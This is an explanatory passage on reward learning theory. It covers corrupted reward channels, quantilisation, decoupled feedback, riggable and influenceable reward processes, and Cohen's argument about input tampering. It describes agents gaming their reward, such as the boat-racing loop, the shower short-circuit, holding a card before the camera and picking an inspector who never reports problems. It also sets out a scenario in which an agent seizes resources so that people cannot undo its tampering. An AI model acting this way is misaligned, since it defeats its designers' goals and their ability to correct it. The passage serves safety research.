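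Whether a finite amount of data is enough for reliable learning depends on which reward functions the learner considers possible. For some lists of answer pairs, each pair responding to one prompt, every way of choosing a winner from each pair fits some possible reward function, which accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. In such a list, no pair's result limits the result of any other. The *alignment dimension* is the length of the longest such list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can reach any desired reliability from a finite amount of data exactly when this dimension is finite.

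For example, suppose people accept any answer up to a certain length, and the learner doesn't know the limit. The longer answer in a pair can never be the only acceptable one, so the dimension is 0, and the learner succeeds by always picking the shortest answer. If the learner also doesn't know whether the limit is a maximum or a minimum, the dimension is 1, and a single pair with only one acceptable answer shows whether to pick the shortest or the longest. The learner doesn't need to find the limit in either case. But if there are infinitely many prompts, and what people accept on one doesn't restrict what they accept on another, the dimension is infinite and no finite set of labels is enough.

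The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers and that every label is correct. The second assumption fails when an evaluator marks a hidden failure as acceptable or when residents disagree about the same route.

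## When is a visible reward signal poor evidence of the true reward?

An agent can observe its reward at every step and still have poor evidence of what its designers want. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a program on a boat-racing game. It learned to collect a high reward by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

### True reward, observed reward and corruption

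Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such cases with two reward functions and a map between them. Each state $s$ has a true reward $r(s)$, but the agent sees

$$\hat r(s) = C_s\big(r(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ is an unknown corruption function. In a reliable state, $C_s$ leaves the number unchanged. In another of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into 1. An agent can remove random noise by averaging many readings, but the shower gives the same wrong reading every time.

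The probability distribution over what the agent observes depends on the true reward only through the observed reward $\hat r$. If two combinations of true reward and corruption produce the same observed rewards, and the environment otherwise works the same way, the agent cannot tell them apart from experience.

Suppose an app rates the delivery robot's routes from 0 to 1, and the robot has no other information about its reward. The ratings may be accurate, or the scale may be reversed so that high numbers mean bad routes.

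| | App's rating | True reward if the app is right | True reward if the scale is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Route B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the robot takes route A on a share $x$ of its runs, it loses $0.2(1-x)$ per run in the first case and $0.2x$ in the second. The two losses add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more, which is half the loss from always choosing the worse route.

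Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, whatever policy it follows. The proof pairs each reward function $r$ with its mirror image $1-r$ and adjusts the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards in both cases. The agent then behaves identically in both, so its two total true rewards over $t$ steps add up to $t$. The best policy in one case is the worst in the other, so the agent's two regrets add up to the difference in total true reward between the best and worst policies. At least one of the regrets is therefore half that difference or more.

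If the corruption has no limits, either route could be worth 1 and the other 0, whatever the app shows. Every policy then loses at least 0.5 per run in the worst case, which is what a robot would lose by ignoring the app and tossing a coin.

The same bound appears in related problems. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that is rewarded for being in one of two states but doesn't know which. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is, and whose evidence about the reward could therefore be wrong in any way.

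### When only a few readings are wrong

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose an agent can move freely between ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and knows that at most two of these are wrong. A Bayesian agent visits every state and then stays in the one with the highest expected true reward, perhaps the one with an observed reward of 1. But the same observations are possible if that state's true reward is 0.1 and the true reward of the state observed as 0.1 is 1. In that case, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step from then on.

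Everitt and colleagues show that this can happen both to an agent that maximises its readings and to one that uses them only as evidence of the true reward. This is a worst-case result. The second agent may consider such a world very unlikely, and no other policy has a higher expected true reward under its own prior.

Randomising helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In *quantilisation*, the agent picks at random from all the states with readings above a threshold and stays there. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 or more favourably. With a threshold of about 0.97, the agent chooses from roughly 32 states, so it is unlikely to pick the corrupt one, and its expected loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The method offers the delivery robot little protection, because with two routes and one possible wrong rating,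 the same formula gives an upper limit of 0.91 on the loss per run.

### Readings taken from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward for a state only by visiting that state. If the shower breaks a household robot's reward sensor, the robot has no other reading to compare with the false one. Everitt and colleagues therefore study *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask somebody while it is in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

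Suppose the delivery robot receives its ratings by radio and knows that the radio distorts them on at most one of the two routes. If the robot hears only A's rating on A and only B's rating on B, either rating could be wrong. For example, the robot might hear 0.8 for A when the true reward is 0.3. Now suppose it hears both ratings on both routes, and each time they are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. These ratings must be correct, because the radio would have to distort them on both routes for them to be wrong.

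If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent must be able to read each state's reward either from a state it knows to be reliable or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 2$, readings from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and agree with each other, and at most two are wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under this condition, an agent that can travel between all the states learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The average regret of a Bayesian agent that maximises true reward goes to zero.

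The majority vote works only if the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what is being rated. If every rating came from the same delivery log, which doesn't mention birds, the robot would receive the same wrong rating everywhere. Without some limit on the corruption, an agent can't distinguish ratings that are all correct from ratings that are all consistently wrong.

Some sources of feedback meet the condition more easily than others. An agent can hear stories about human values in many places, and a supervisor can evaluate its behaviour in a laboratory where the equipment is known to work. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because each action gives the agent information only about states that are easy to reach from the current one.

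Everitt and colleagues give an example with two rooms, in which the agent always perceives the supervisor trying to stay in the second room. The supervisor may prefer that room, or may be trying to leave while the agent's sensors misread the attempt. In either case, the supervisor's attempts succeed only half the time, so the agent sees the same movements, and the first room offers no further evidence. An agent that considers faulty sensors unlikely will stay in the second room forever, even if the supervisor prefers the first.

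### The number, or what the number measures

So far, the agent has encountered corruption by accident, but a capable agent might also cause it deliberately. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) reviewed arguments that agents such as AIXI would seek power to control their own reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen explains it in an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defends its assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

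The argument starts with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera sees. If the agent tests them by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera, it receives the number on the card.

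The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis improbable. Suppose a delivery robot gets its reward this way and earns 0.6 per round by working. If it spends a round holding up a card that reads 1, it earns 1 under the camera hypothesis and 0 under the box hypothesis, because it makes no delivery. If the card works, the robot can leave it there and earn 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a probability $p$ for the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile if

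$$100 \times 0.4\,p > 0.6\,(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 1.5%. A robot that cared only about the next five rounds would need $p$ to be above 23%.

The calculation assumes that nobody removes the card. According to Cohen, an agent that plans far ahead would try to make sure nobody does, and the surest way would be to take control of any resources people could use to stop it. The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses how each could fail.

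| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does | It does well without modelling its reward |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it pessimistic or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis | It has only ever played chess, so "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
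| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards, or no longer sees any |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Its designers seal it in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | No agent ever becomes that advanced |

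The first four assumptions imply only that the agent will run a test. The danger to people comes from the last two, which concern what a very advanced agent could do with the result.

Some critics reject the first assumption. In the post "Reward is not the optimization target", Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming something the agent wants. For example, people don't usually organise their lives around maximising dopamine. Cohen replies in an essay that people are born with many of their goals, whereas an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the score to work out what to do.

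The video games show that a successful agent must learn from its score. They don't show that it would rather change the score than play well, because it could treat the score as evidence of what the game's designers intended. The card test can't settle whether the signal is the goal or only evidence of it. The hypothesis that the true reward is the number on the box, and that the card gives a false reading, predicts the same result as the hypothesis that the true reward is whatever the camera sees. The test shows where the signal comes from, but not what it is supposed to measure. Cohen's conclusion therefore applies to agents that try to maximise the signal itself, as the standard formulation of reinforcement learning requires. For any other agent, whether the conclusion holds depends on how the prior connects the signal to the goal.

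Designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding up cards during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. But a slightly amended camera hypothesis would still fit, with the reward being what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen leaves open whether enough corrections like this could make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it.

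Another option is to stop showing the agent its reward and tell it so. It then has no reason to run the test, because the two hypotheses will never again predict different observations. Its best policy is to maximise the posterior-mean reward, which gives weight to both hypotheses. Cohen suggests that a very capable agent could nearly satisfy both by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera and also making the world better. But this agent could still be harmful, because it would devote vast resources to protecting the card.

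### Rewards the agent can steer

An agent may also be able to influence what it later counts as its reward. Suppose the delivery robot can call one of two inspectors before its first run. One is always right about the birds, and the other never reports a disturbance. The robot knows this and thinks the probability of a disturbance is 0.4. Its designers have told it to subtract 0.5 from its reward for each run on A if the inspector it calls reports a disturbance, and nothing otherwise.

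| Inspector | Expected reward per run if the report sets the penalty | Expected reward per run if the report is evidence about the birds |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Never reports a disturbance | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A robot that follows these instructions calls the second inspector, because it can then use A without a penalty. It calculates that it earns 0.80 per run, but its expected true reward is 0.60. If it instead treats the report as evidence, it calls the first inspector, because the second always gives the same answer and so provides no information.

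Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function that the process produces. Let $P(r \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to reward function $r$ after a complete history $h$. The process is unriggable if, from every point onwards, the average

$$\sum_h P^\pi(h) \sum_r P(r \mid h)\, r$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability of the history, averaged over the agent's prior for the environment. The robot's instructions are riggable, because calling the first inspector gives an average penalty of 0.2 and calling the second gives 0. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a closely related problem, an agent's incentive to tamper with feedback.

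An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *influenceable*, because the agent's choice affects which reward function it gets in each case, even though the average stays the same.

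In the experiments, the child who asks its parents for career advice is an agent on a small grid. It can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces its reward by 0.1, and the answer from the first parent it asks sets its reward function. Until it asks, it gives each career a probability of 1/2. The experimenters define the mother's answer as correct and compare this agent with one that treats her answer as a fact to discover.

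| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the agent does | Reward by its own calculation | Correct reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

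In the first case, the agent already knows what its mother will say but has to make the trip for her answer to count, even though going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. The third process is unriggable but influenceable. Both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but when they disagree, the agent's choice of whom to ask decides its career.

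### Treating the reward as a fact

These incentives disappear if the process is uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on the environment. Let $w(\mu)$ be the agent's prior for environment $\mu$, and let $P(r \mid \mu)$ be the probability of each reward function in that environment. After a history $h$, the agent's belief is

$$P(r \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(r \mid \mu)\, w(\mu \mid h).$$

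The agent's probability of $r$, averaged over everything it might observe, always equals $\sum_\mu P(r \mid \mu)\,w(\mu)$, whatever the agent does. The robot can choose a more informative inspector but, as with the warden's survey, it can't expect the report to make the penalty less likely.

For this to work, the robot has to use the same probabilities to predict a report and to interpret it. If it expects the second inspector to say "no disturbance" whatever the truth is, it can't treat that answer as proof. To learn the truth, the robot also needs an accurate prior. A robot that wrongly believed both inspectors were always right would have no incentive to choose the second one, but it would be misled if it happened to.

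The prior must also cover cases where the sources disagree. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the designers must specify in advance which career is right, or how probable each is. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers would also have to define what counts as asking a parent, and that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers may therefore have to give up some of their ability to correct the agent later if they want to remove its incentive to steer the process.

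Armstrong and colleagues solve this problem by basing the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the number itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had it never been switched on. The comparison agent on the grid works this way, with a default policy of going straight to the mother.

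Cohen discusses a similar design by Tom Everitt, in which the agent uses only the rewards it would have received under a policy known to be safe. The agent still has to work out what those rewards would have been, and the safe policy limits what it can learn from them. Such a policy would never put a card in front of the camera, so the rewards can't show whether the goal is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent has no incentive to test this with a card, but it has to act on a weighted average of the two hypotheses forever.
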